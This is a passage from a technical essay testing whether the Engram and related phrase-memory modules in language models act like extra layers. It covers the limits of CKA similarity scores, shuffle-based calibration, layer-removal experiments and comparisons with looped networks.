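They also had a third network, Dense-4B, that could have served as a rough control. It has the same 30 layers and training data as MoE-27B, but no experts and no memory. If layer 5 of Dense-4B also matched about layer 12 of MoE-27B, the shift could not be attributed to Engram. A match near layer 5 would make the Engram result more convincing, although Dense-4B is a weaker model and so an imperfect substitute for a second seed.

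Calculating the index in the other direction would test whether Engram's head start is real, and it requires only the existing 900 scores. If Engram is seven layers ahead, layer 12 of the baseline should match about layer 5 of Engram, a shift of minus seven rather than plus seven. If both networks have a plateau from layer 5 to layer 19, layer 12 of the baseline should match about layer 12 of Engram, and layer 5 of the baseline should appear to be seven layers ahead of Engram, the same shift as in the original direction.

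### Matching networks of different depth

Even a well-controlled shift of seven layers may not be equivalent to adding seven layers. To convert the shift into a number of added layers, researchers need to know how the layers of a deeper network correspond to those of a shallower one.

Csordás and colleagues investigated this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map f to predict the larger model's hidden state from the smaller model's, and measured the relative error:

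error = ‖h_large − f(h_small)‖ / ‖h_large‖

Unlike CKA, this measure is asymmetric, because it tests only whether the large model's hidden state can be reconstructed from the small model's. If the large model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, those layers should be hard to predict from any layer of the small one. The best matches were instead at equal relative depth, so Csordás and colleagues concluded that the deeper model probably spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

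Kornblith and colleagues found the same pattern with CKA in image classifiers, where the layers of a deeper network fell between those of a shallower one. Neither result rules out new computation altogether. The prediction error is relative to the length of the whole hidden state, so the prediction could miss a small but important new component without the error rising much.

Two simple models show what this means for Engram. Suppose the lookup saves s layers of work. Under absolute matching, every remaining layer does as much as a baseline layer, so layer j matches layer j + s. Under relative matching, Engram behaves like the top 30 layers of a network with 30 + s layers, which spreads the baseline's computation evenly over its whole depth. Then

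matched depth = (j + s) · 30 / (30 + s)

For layer 5 to match layer 12, s has to be 7 under absolute matching but about 11.7 under relative matching. The same observation could therefore stand for seven extra layers or nearly twelve. The two models make different predictions for the rest of the network:

| Engram layer | Absolute matching, s = 7 | Relative matching, s = 11.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 12 |
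| 10 | 17 | 15.6 |
| 15 | 22 | 19.2 |
| 20 | 27 | 22.8 |
| 25 | past the baseline's last layer | 26.4 |
| 30 | past the baseline's last layer | 30 |

With absolute matching, Engram completes the baseline's computation at layer 23 and has seven layers left for new computation, which is close to how Cheng and colleagues explain the reasoning gains. Relative matching gives a larger number of "extra" layers, but each Engram layer then covers only 0.72 of a baseline layer, and the freed layers go into smaller steps rather than new computation.

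The full curve of the index could help decide between them, because the predictions differ by about three layers at layer 15 and four at layer 20. The second Engram module, at layer 15, complicates the comparison by adding another lookup halfway up. Near the top, the similarities themselves are important, because layers doing new work should not closely resemble any baseline layer, but the index would still assign them a number no higher than 30.

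Zheng and colleagues report that Lngram's shift is clearest in the middle of the network, which fits neither model. Absolute matching predicts a constant shift until the network runs out of baseline layers to match, and relative matching predicts a shift that shrinks steadily from the bottom up.

A layer in one network may have no single counterpart in the other, in which case a matched depth of, say, 12 is only the centre of a band of corresponding layers. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained maps for 42 pairings of seven language models. Each map reconstructed every layer of one model from a weighted mixture of all the layers of the other, so the weights showed which layers corresponded. Much of the weight lay near equal relative depth, but the band often curved away from it around the middle,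 especially when the models had different numbers of layers. Allowing only one source layer for each target layer made the reconstructions substantially worse.

Sudakov and colleagues also tried setting the weights from CKA scores instead of learning them. For models of similar size, they measured how often a reconstructed hidden state was closer to the true one than to any other. It was closest 54% of the time with CKA weights and 73% of the time when they paired layers at equal relative depth. The CKA weights may have done worse because of how they were calculated from the scores, which spread the weight over many layers when the scores were similar. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the layers with the highest CKA are the best counterparts for other purposes.

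Their most accurate maps changed with the prompt, and versions that used one fixed map for all prompts did worse. If the correspondence between layers depends on the text, a single shift measured at the ends of names can't describe a whole network.

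## Checking whether a similarity score supports a claim about mechanism

CKA scores match layer 5 of Engram-27B to layer 12 of the baseline, MoE-27B. Cheng and colleagues infer from this that Engram's early layers do work that the baseline does much later. That inference takes four steps, and each can fail even if the earlier ones hold.

| Step | What can break it |
|---|---|
| A high score means that the two layers arrange these inputs alike | Too few inputs, a few extreme inputs, or similarity that the inputs already had |
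| Layers with a similar arrangement hold the same information | The score mostly reflects a few directions of large variation |
| Layers with the same information serve the same function for later layers | Later layers may read different parts of the information, or none of it |
| Layers with the same function use the same mechanism | Different computations can produce the same hidden state |

The depth explanation holds only if Engram's later layers use its early state the way the baseline's later layers use the state they receive. The mechanisms above the lookup must also match, so that layer 6 of Engram does roughly the work of layer 13 in MoE-27B. Nobody claims that the two models recognise a phrase by the same mechanism.

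### Few inputs and many dimensions

CKA can give a high score to two layers that have nothing in common. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a few hundred random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. If the inputs' activations are like this in both layers, each input is similar only to itself, and the two similarity matrices look alike whatever the layers represent. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the score for unrelated random data approaches 1 as the number of features grows relative to the number of inputs.

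Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average score after a random shuffle of one layer's inputs:

chance CKA = √(D₁ · D₂) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of inputs, and D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers. If λ stands for the variance along each of a layer's principal directions, then

D = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

A layer that varies equally along 50 directions has an effective dimension of 50. The table applies the formula to random hidden states.

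| Inputs | Chance CKA, 2,560 directions in equal use | Chance CKA, 50 directions in equal use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

Real networks are probably closer to the right-hand column. Davari, Horoi and colleagues note in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022) that hidden states usually have a much smaller effective dimension than their number of coordinates.

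The inflation also affects which layers match best. For a given Engram layer, the chance score is higher for baseline layers with a larger effective dimension, which biases the best match towards those layers. If those layers are in the middle of the baseline, early Engram layers will appear to do the work of deeper baseline layers.

Cheng and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using the unbiased estimator of HSIC. Shi and colleagues prove that the average chance score with this estimator is zero for every pair of layers. The standard deviation of the chance scores is about 0.014 with 100 inputs and 0.0014 with 1,000, and scores can fall slightly below zero.

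An unbiased score still depends on which inputs the researchers chose. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA became stable with ten images for each of a thousand classes. A version that emphasises close neighbours needed about three times as many images, and even then varied slightly more than the others.

### Extreme inputs and dominant directions

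Davari and colleagues proved that moving a single input far enough can almost erase the similarity between a layer and its own copy. In the limit, for large n,

CKA ≈ r · √D / n

where r is the squared length of the moved state before the move, relative to the average. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 and a typical state (r = 1), the score falls from 1 to about 0.001, although 9,999 inputs have not moved.

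Another test used an image classifier's hidden states for 10,000 training images. Shifting one group of these states in a direction that did not affect how a linear classifier separated the classes lowered CKA to nearly 0. The same linear classifier still classified both the original and shifted states with more than 90% accuracy. Shifting the state for a single image had the same effect, though it had to move much further.

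Extreme inputs can also raise the score. Suppose one input out of 1,000 produces a hidden state a hundred times longer than the others in both layers. The ordinary CKA formula then gives about 0.99 or higher, even if the layers arrange the other 999 inputs in unrelated ways. The unbiased estimator leaves out each input's comparison with itself, which protects against a single shared outlier but not against several that point in the same direction.

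In a well-known example, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2021) found that very wide or deep image networks had large blocks of layers with nearly identical representations. Davari and colleagues recount that follow-up work in 2022 traced the blocks to a few dominant images with similar characteristics. A similar block in MoE-27B would be one source of the near-ties that distort the soft alignment index.

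Switching to another measure does not always solve the problem. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) disturbed 2% of the points in a dataset and left the rest identical. CKA and two measures based on nearest neighbours all eventually dropped to near zero. The paper recommends measures that use only the order of distances, because the share of outliers limits how much their scores can change.

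### Similarity already present in the inputs

Two untrained networks can score as similar because they received the same inputs. If two photographs have similar pixels, almost any first layer will give them similar hidden states. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* shows this with 20 images and the first layers of two pairs of image classifiers. One pair had random weights, and the other was a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. The paper corrects for this by using regression to remove the similarity between inputs from each layer's similarity matrix before comparing the layers. After correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the related pair scored 0.72.

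Davari and colleagues saw the same problem in early layers. They compared a network that had learned to classify images with one that had memorised random labels and one that had learned nothing. CKA between their early layers was high, but their filters looked completely different, and probes confirmed that the features were not equally useful.

Two named entities can share tokens, just as two images can have similar pixels. "Ohio River" and "Hudson River" end in the same token, so any language model starts with the same vector for both names at the position where Cheng and colleagues took their hidden states. This resemblance should be strongest in the earliest layers of both networks, so it would favour matches between early layers and is more likely to hide a positive layer shift than to create one.

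Two layers could have a high CKA score even if they group names using different information. Suppose that layer 12 of the baseline groups names by the type of thing they refer to, while layer 5 of Engram groups them by typical words such as "River", "University" and "Prince". If those words reveal the type of nearly every entity in the test set, the two groupings will be almost the same and CKA will be high. Researchers could check for this by using names whose words are misleading, such as those of people named after cities.

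### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. It compares the observed score with scores from data in which the inputs no longer correspond. In their synthetic tests, they used 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level:

1. Compute the observed score s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network and compute the score again, 200 times.
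3. Sort all 201 scores from lowest to highest and take the 191st as the threshold τ.
4. Report the calibrated score, which is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.
5. Report the p-value, which is the share of the 201 scores that are at least as high as s.

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.56 if the threshold is 0.10, but only 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50.

The earlier example with "Diana", "Charles" and "Paris" is small enough to try every shuffle. Layers A and C had a CKA of 0.95. Of the six ways to pair their inputs, two give 0.95 and four give 0.47. The average is 0.63, as the chance formula predicts, and a third of the pairings score as high as the correct one. With only three inputs, a CKA of 0.95 is therefore almost no evidence that the layers are related.

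Taking the best score from many layer pairs raises the chance level again, because the highest of 900 random scores is well above their average. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all layers at once, record the highest score from each shuffle, and use these scores to set the threshold. The same method would work for the soft alignment index, which also selects the highest scores.

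They used this calibration to re-examine a 2024 claim that models' representations converge as they become more capable, even between vision and language models. They tested 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 images and their captions. The raw CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with the language models' capability, but calibration reduced this to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours two models share. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence of convergence on the inputs' overall arrangement.

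Shi and colleagues dispute part of that conclusion. The calibration threshold for a maximum follows the layer pair with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest observed score. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.40 and a large model's best layer scores 0.45, and each of these layers has a threshold of 0.05 on its own. If another layer raises the overall threshold to 0.15 in the small model and 0.30 in the large one, the calibrated maxima are 0.29 and 0.21. The large model then seems less similar than the small one, even though its best layer scores higher and has the same individual threshold.

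They tested this on four families of language models, each compared with 17 vision models. The table shows the correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA score.

| Language models | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With the layer fixed in advance, at either the middle or the end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four model families. Calibration barely changed the trend in unbiased CKA. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results each rest on only three model sizes, so neither trend is statistically significant alone.

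The result also depended on how the data were prepared. In the middle layers, the BLOOMZ trend was 0.70 when Shi and colleagues clipped extreme values before rescaling the hidden states, and −1.00 when they only rescaled. Neighbour overlap depends on the number of inputs. With ten neighbours, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384.

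For Engram, an ordinary shuffle is too easy a test. Engram-27B and MoE-27B were trained on the same text, so most of their layers should score above chance. Such scores would not show that Engram-27B's layer 5 matches MoE-27B's layer 12 better than its layer 5, so the comparison with a second seed is still necessary. A harder test would shuffle names only within their type, such as people or rivers. The shuffled data would then keep the broad grouping by type, and only finer agreement could push a score above the threshold. Gröger and colleagues require restricted shuffles like this when inputs come in groups, because their statistical guarantee assumes that inputs are interchangeable.

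### What a similar arrangement can leave out

*Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* points out that if two layers had exactly the same full matrix of distances between inputs, any linear probe could recover the same information from both. CKA compresses that matrix into one number, so two layers can score 0.95 and still differ in ways that matter.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether similarity scores detect such differences. According to Davari and colleagues, Ding's team removed the directions along which a layer's hidden states varied least, and probe accuracy fell significantly while CKA hardly changed. In a phrase memory, the removed directions could be the ones that distinguish Diana from Charles in the three-name example.

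The amount of variation along a direction is a poor guide to its importance. *Representation Biases* describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. Both features had the same role in the output, but the easy one accounted for much more of the variation in the last hidden layer. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), this imbalance also distorted comparisons between networks made with representational similarity analysis (RSA), an older relative of CKA from neuroscience. Networks that compute the same two features should have scored as the most similar, but the scores also depended heavily on which features were easy.

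RSA has led to a long dispute over whether image classifiers are good models of the brain. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* notes that networks with high RSA scores often fail to reproduce the results of psychological experiments on vision. It shows that two systems can easily get high scores while classifying objects in different ways, if the test images contain confounds like the one in the "River" example. Such systems differ in function as well as information, because they respond differently once the confound is removed.

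### Equal functions with different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied the relation between representation and function in networks simple enough for exact proofs. Their network has two layers and no non-linear step:

hidden state = W₁ · x
output = W₂ · W₁ · x

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with Q · W₁ and W₂ with W₂ · Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ · Q cancels, but it can change the hidden states a great deal. If Q stretches one direction tenfold, the next layer divides by ten, but CKA can still drop sharply, as it did when the contrast between Diana and Charles grew in the three-name example.

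The proofs describe every solution that reaches the lowest possible error, and most of these solutions allow almost any hidden states. Braun and colleagues illustrated this by arranging the hidden states in the shape of an elephant. They then trained a non-linear network on handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden states for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

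Two networks can have the same hidden states and different outputs, because their later weights can transform those states differently. In simulations, how accurately one network's hidden states linearly predicted another's depended more on the type of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. The accuracy of linear maps between models, such as those that Csordás and colleagues trained, therefore may not show whether the models compute the same function.

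One condition restores the link. Suppose that small random errors disturb the weights. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra loss then grows with

‖W₁ · X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains all the inputs. The solutions that minimise this sum all have the same similarity matrix, which the training data determine. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not have this effect, and neither does good performance on new data. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that favour small weights may explain why real networks often end up with similar representations.

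Shi and colleagues' experiments with linear autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their input, support this. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of training runs reached a CKA of 0.99, however much data they used. With a penalty, pairs reliably reached it when trained on about 4,000 or more examples. Their image classifiers followed the theory less closely. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, add that symmetries in the inputs can also allow representations that work equally well to have different similarity matrices.

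Davari and colleagues showed how much a heatmap of layer similarity can change in a trained network. They took an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to change the similarity between its layers while preserving its outputs.

| Target for the heatmap | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
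| All layers as different as possible | 85.4% |

They also produced heatmaps that looked like a Christmas tree and a carrot, again with little loss of accuracy. In the network whose layers were all made similar, training had moved part of one image class far from the rest, much as their theorem would suggest.

Even if two networks computed the same function, they could do so by different mechanisms. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* argues that standard similarity measures cannot distinguish networks with the same internal circuits from networks whose combined outputs only look the same. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) objects on philosophical grounds that different similarity measures pair up different parts of a network and a brain, and that nothing within the method determines which pairing is relevant.

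### Comparisons under fixed conditions

Similarity scores can still be useful despite these results. Many of the counterexamples needed deliberate manipulation, and two networks with the same design, data and training method are unlikely to differ in such artificial ways. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA or on recent work that uses it. Their warning applies especially when the training procedure is unknown, inconsistent or uncontrolled.

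There is good evidence that a difference between two similarity scores can be informative even when neither score means much alone, provided that the inputs, estimator, preparation and layers stay the same. When Kornblith and colleagues compared image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, CKA almost always matched layers at the same position. The trends that Shi and colleagues measured at fixed layers also kept their direction after calibration.

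The Engram comparison meets many of these conditions, but the module itself changes the hidden states in a way that CKA handles badly. If its gates open more for familiar names than for obscure ones, and the added vectors have a large common component, the module moves one group of inputs relative to the others. Davari and colleagues' theorem covers this type of change. The shift could raise or lower the match with a given baseline layer even if the network processes the names in the same way.

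Researchers could estimate this effect by subtracting the average memory vector, scaled by each input's gate, from the hidden states just after the module and then recomputing CKA. If the match with deeper baseline layers remained, a simple shift in the hidden states for familiar names would not explain it.

### Memory Grafting and the copied states

*Memory Grafting*, from May 2026, is a useful test case because the source of its tables' contents is known. It filled the tables with hidden states from a larger language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, instead of learning them from scratch. The tables covered the million most frequent phrases of each length from two to four tokens. Each entry was the larger model's hidden state at the end of a phrase, from layer 8 in one table and layer 24 in another. These vectors stayed fixed while a much smaller model learned to use them through trained matrices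 and gates. For phrases that weren't in the tables, the smaller model used an ordinary Engram memory.

In models with 2.8 billion trainable parameters, the average score on nine benchmarks was 53.86 with the grafted memory, compared with 52.43 with Engram and 51.95 for the baseline.

The developers then used CKA to compare each small model with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Shallow layers of the model with grafted memory matched deep Qwen layers more clearly than shallow layers of the baseline or the Engram model did. The developers concluded that functions similar to those of deep Qwen layers begin to appear earlier in this model's stack, and they took the result as evidence that it incorporates the stored features.

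But the small model contains hidden states from the same network that serves as the reference. Suppose that its own hidden states are unrelated to Qwen's, and that the memory adds an exact copy of a Qwen state along separate directions. If both parts have the same effective dimension and f is the copy's share of the total variance, the unbiased CKA with Qwen is about

f / √( (1 − f)² + f² )

A copy that makes up 10% of the variance gives a CKA score of 0.11, rising to 0.39 at 30% and 0.71 at 50%. Later layers don't have to use the copy to produce these scores, because the residual stream carries it upwards until other updates outweigh it. A trained matrix maps the table into the stream, but CKA ignores rotation, so the matrix may not remove the resemblance.

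Other experiments in the study do show that the network uses the memory. Where a phrase matched the table, the gates were open and the memory changed the scores for the next token. A heatmap can't provide this evidence of an effect on the output. But the effect doesn't show that the small model's later layers process the stored state as Qwen's later layers would.

The effect of changing the source layer is evidence against a simple link between resemblance and benefit. The developers took vectors from different layers of Qwen and found that layer 6 gave about the largest improvement in loss, while deeper layers could make the loss worse. They suggest that deep states are harder for a small model to interpret. If resembling deep Qwen layers were valuable in itself, states copied from those layers should have helped more.

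Direct copying is a weaker explanation for why a model with a single grafted layer also matched deep Qwen layers better than the baselines did. The single-layer model in the benchmark tests used states from layer 6, so if the heatmap comes from the same model, that model had no deep states to copy. However, layer 6 of Qwen may already resemble its deeper layers on frequent phrases. Comparing those layers within Qwen would show whether it does.

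The developers also built tables from DeepSeek-V2-Lite and GLM-4.7-Flash, so they could have compared each small model with a network that did not supply its table. If the model with Qwen's states also matched deep layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at shallower positions, copying from the reference could not fully explain the similarity. GLM-4.7-Flash would be a poor reference because a single direction nearly dominates the vectors from its layer 28 and could determine the CKA score.

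Another control would measure similarity only at positions where no phrase matches the grafted table. The memory can't insert a Qwen state there, so any remaining similarity must come from earlier positions or from what the small model learned in training. The study doesn't report this comparison, or the inputs, sample size, estimator and chance level behind its heatmaps.

Engram's table holds no states from MoE-27B, so copying can't explain Engram's layer shift. But training could produce table vectors that resemble the phrase representations in MoE-27B's middle layers. Engram's layer 5 would then match MoE-27B's layer 12 because it carries such a vector, even if Engram's layers 3 to 5 had added nothing to it.

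### Checks to report beside a heatmap

- The number and type of inputs, the CKA estimator, any clipping or rescaling, and each layer's effective dimension.
- The score after shuffling inputs, both freely and within groups, with the same selection of layers as in the main result.
- Scores for layer pairs chosen in advance, next to any maximum or average of the best matches.
- The heatmap without the longest 1% of hidden states, and again without the direction of largest variation.
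- The same heatmap for a second seed and for an untrained network.
- A second measure with different weaknesses, such as neighbour overlap, with the number of neighbours and inputs.
- For a memory built from another model, a reference network that did not supply the memory, and separate results for positions with and without a match.
- At least one test of whether later layers use the matched state, such as removing it or stitching it into the other network.

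## Testing whether the module can be traded for layers

If adding Engram is equivalent to adding layers, some deeper network without Engram should perform equally well. Researchers can test this by training deeper networks and comparing results, without examining hidden states.

### Reading an equivalent depth off a curve

Researchers plot the baselines' validation loss against depth. The performance-equivalent depth is the number of layers at which this curve reaches the modified network's loss.

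Whether the module can be traded for layers depends on what stays fixed as the baselines get deeper. The table gives invented losses for three series of baselines that share a 12-layer network.

| Layers | Width fixed | Parameters fixed | Training compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.800 | 1.800 | 1.800 |
| 16 | 1.770 | 1.785 | 1.790 |
| 24 | 1.740 | 1.775 | 1.795 |
| 36 | 1.720 | 1.785 | 1.820 |

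Suppose a 12-layer network with a memory has a loss of 1.780. With width fixed, the baseline curve reaches 1.780 two thirds of the way from 12 to 16 layers, so the memory is worth 2.7 layers. But each extra layer also adds parameters and compute, so the 2.7 layers include the benefit of a larger network. With parameters fixed, deeper baselines have to be narrower, and the curve first reaches 1.780 at 20 layers, so the same memory is worth eight layers. With training compute fixed, deeper baselines have to train on fewer tokens, and none of them gets below 1.790, so the memory has no equivalent in layers.

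The starting depth also matters. In the fixed-width series, a memory that lowers the loss of a 24-layer network by the same 0.020 brings it to 1.720, which the baseline reaches at 36 layers, so the gain is equivalent to 12 layers instead of 2.7. Chance variation in the loss also has a larger effect on the equivalent depth of deeper networks. An error of 0.005 in the loss changes the equivalent depth by less than one layer near 14 layers and by about three layers near 36. A study should therefore report the losses next to any figure in layers.

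Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues report such a curve. With a mixture-of-experts model, researchers could run a useful fourth series, adding layers at fixed width and removing experts to keep the total parameter count constant, though compute per token would still rise.

### Lngram with one layer removed

Zheng and colleagues made the trade in the opposite direction by removing one layer from their 24-layer network with the Lngram memory. They trained the 23-layer version in the same way on 35 billion tokens and compared it with the 24-layer baseline. The table shows the share of questions each network answered correctly.

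| Test | Baseline, 24 layers | Lngram, 24 layers | Lngram, 23 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.4394 | 0.4481 | 0.4475 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.2435 | 0.2619 | 0.2300 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.6830 | 0.7100 | 0.7080 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.5272 | 0.5312 | 0.5438 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.6801 | 0.6926 | 0.6740 |
| Average | 0.5146 | 0.5288 | 0.5207 |

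The 23-layer network beat the baseline on average, though it had slightly fewer parameters in total (1.9 billion against 2 billion) and used slightly fewer per token (0.40 billion against 0.42 billion). It scored lower on MMLU and PIQA, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that the memory can't fully replace depth.

The MMLU result is weak evidence for that conclusion. The questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and all three networks scored between 23% and 26.2%. Networks this small probably can't do better than guessing. A preference for one answer letter can also shift a score by a point or two, because the letters are not correct equally often.

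The number of layers the memory seems to be worth also depends heavily on MMLU. On the five-test average, the memory adds 1.4 points and removing a layer lowers the score by 0.8. If removing each further layer lowered the score by the same amount, the network would fall to the baseline's level after losing about 1.7 layers. Without MMLU, the memory adds 1.3 points and removing a layer lowers the score by only 0.2, which would make the memory worth about six layers. The CKA shift of two to three layers lies between these figures, so the removal test neither confirms nor contradicts it. Testing versions with 22, 21 and 20 layers would have narrowed the range.

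Chance could account for much of the difference between the 23-layer network and the baseline. Zheng and colleagues tested statistical significance only for the 24-layer version, whose gain on WinoGrande had a 95% interval of −1.9 to +2.7 points. The 23-layer network's lead of 1.7 points on that test falls within that range. Removing a layer raised the WinoGrande score, which is more likely to be noise than a benefit of having fewer layers. The intervals also account only for the choice of questions, not for variation between training runs.

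The most important missing comparison is a 23-layer baseline without a memory. Loss changes slowly with depth in networks of this size, so an ordinary 23-layer network might score about as well as the 24-layer one. Lngram's success with 23 layers would then be weak evidence that the memory replaced the missing layer.

Longer training also reduced the memory's benefit. Zheng and colleagues trained the 24-layer networks again on 140 billion tokens, and the memory's average gain on the four tests common to both experiments fell from 1.5 points to 0.5. They suggest that, with more data, the baseline learns more of the local patterns itself. The number of layers a memory can replace may therefore depend on when training stops, and the 23-layer network might not have kept its lead with longer training.

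### Where in the network a memory works best

If a lookup saves layers by replacing phrase assembly, it should help most when placed before the layers that assemble phrases. A lookup halfway up the network would supply a vector for "Princess of Wales" after earlier layers had already computed the phrase's meaning.

Cheng and colleagues' placement experiment is consistent with this prediction. They added a memory of 1.6 billion parameters to a 12-layer network and trained a separate version for each position. Without the memory, the loss was 1.808. The loss was lowest, at 1.770, with the memory at layer 2. It was higher at layer 1, and it increased as the memory moved to deeper layers. Splitting the same memory between layers 2 and 6 gave a loss of 1.768.

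They explain the pattern as a trade-off. An early module can replace more of the phrase assembly than a later one, but its gate has less context. The two-module version gets some of each benefit, although its advantage of 0.002 is small enough to be chance.

The advantage of layer 2 doesn't prove that the lookup replaces any of the early layers' work. Eleven layers can use a vector added at layer 2, but only two can use one added at layer 11. Any useful information might help more when more layers can process it, even if it replaced none of the early layers' work.

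*FactorEngram* found that its module worked best at a very different depth. Its memory builds each phrase vector from shared components, each with its own gate. In a 24-layer network with 340 million parameters, results generally improved as a single module moved from the earliest layers towards the middle. *FactorEngram* chose layer 12 for this module and then, with it fixed there, layer 10 for a second. A network should have assembled most phrases by those layers, so the benefit must come largely from something else, such as stored facts or a better choice of what to retrieve.

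The two studies used different criteria, which may explain part of the conflict. Cheng and colleagues compared losses. The *FactorEngram* developers weighed several results, and retrieval of facts hidden in long texts influenced their choice heavily. They describe layer 12 as near the best on downstream accuracy and retrieval, but don't say that it gave the lowest perplexity. *FactorEngram* also has a gate for each component, while Engram has a single gate per stream. Gating each component involves more decisions, so it may benefit more from the context available in the middle layers.

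Placement may also affect attempts to reproduce Engram. In the *FactorEngram* study, adding Engram lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 23.19 to 22.29 in the 340-million-parameter network, but raised it slightly, from 15.57 to 15.60, in a one-billion-parameter network. The study's default positions are layers 10 and 12. If its Engram modules were there too, late placement could explain the lack of improvement in the larger network. Running both memories at every position in the same network, and reporting the loss each time, would show whether it does.

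A vector added early in the network may do a different job from one added late. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a method for writing personal facts into the tables of small Engram models after training. The models have one module at layer 2 and another around the middle. They recalled facts written into the later module perfectly, but recalled facts written with the same effort into the early module only about a quarter of the time, because the layers above it altered the added vector. This suggests that a vector added late can act almost directly on the output, while one added early is processed further by later layers. Only a vector added early could free layers for other work.

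### Looped networks and the value of a repeated layer

A looped network runs the same block of layers several times, with each pass taking the previous pass's output as its input. A block of 4 layers run six times performs 24 serial steps with the parameters of a 4-layer network. The number of added steps is therefore certain, which makes looped networks a good check on what extra serial depth does to performance. (Papers on looped networks often call the number of layers executed "effective depth", though this is serial depth.)

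In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained looped networks alongside ordinary networks of the same width with 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24 layers. The table lists the equivalent depth of the 4-layer block run six times, estimated by interpolating on the ordinary networks' curve of performance against actual depth.

| Measure | Looped, 4 layers × 6 | 8 layers | 12 layers | 24 layers | Equivalent depth |
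|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 8.79 | 8.75 | 8.16 | 7.40 | 8 |
| Factual questions from memory | 6.7 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 11.2 | 9 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 26.2 | 22.7 | 26.9 | 33.9 | 11 |
| Maths word problems | 24.8 | 17.1 | 26.7 | 29.3 | 11 |
| Reasoning primitives | 56.9 | 33.0 | 35.7 | 47.5 | more than 24 |

The reasoning primitives are short artificial puzzles, such as working out d from "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b". Twenty added steps improve perplexity as much as four extra layers would, but they improve performance on the puzzles more than twenty extra layers would. Anyone who reports a performance-equivalent depth therefore has to say how they measured performance as well as what they held fixed.

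Engram's gains follow a similar pattern, with a small improvement in loss and larger improvements in reasoning than in factual recall. This makes the depth explanation more plausible. But Saunshi and colleagues also produced large reasoning gains without adding any serial steps. They trained an ordinary 24-layer network with a penalty that made the weights of successive four-layer blocks nearly alike. Perplexity barely changed, from 7.40 to 7.38, but scores rose from 47.5 to 57.2 on reasoning primitives and from 29.3 to 36.4 on maths problems. So a change in what the layers learn can improve reasoning at nearly the same loss, without adding layers.

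Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more systematically. In their main experiment, they trained 116 networks that all execute 20 layers. Two layers at the bottom and two at the top run once. Between them is a block of 16, 8, 4 or 2 layers, which runs one, two, four or eight times. They then fitted a formula for the number of ordinary parameters that would give the same loss after training on the same number of tokens:

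equivalent parameters = N₁ + r^φ · N₂

Here N₁ is the number of parameters that run once, N₂ is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of passes. Each pass would be worth as much as a new block if φ were 1, and repetition would add nothing if φ were 0. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

Four passes are then worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9 blocks. The four-pass network has 4 layers that run once and 4 that repeat, so it is worth about 4 + 1.9 · 4 = 11.6 layers of parameters, although it executes 20. In Schwethelm and colleagues' example, a looped network with 410 million parameters matches an ordinary one with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. The ordinary networks in this experiment differed in width, not depth, so 11.6 is the equivalent depth only if adding parameters through extra layers helps as much as adding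 them by widening layers.

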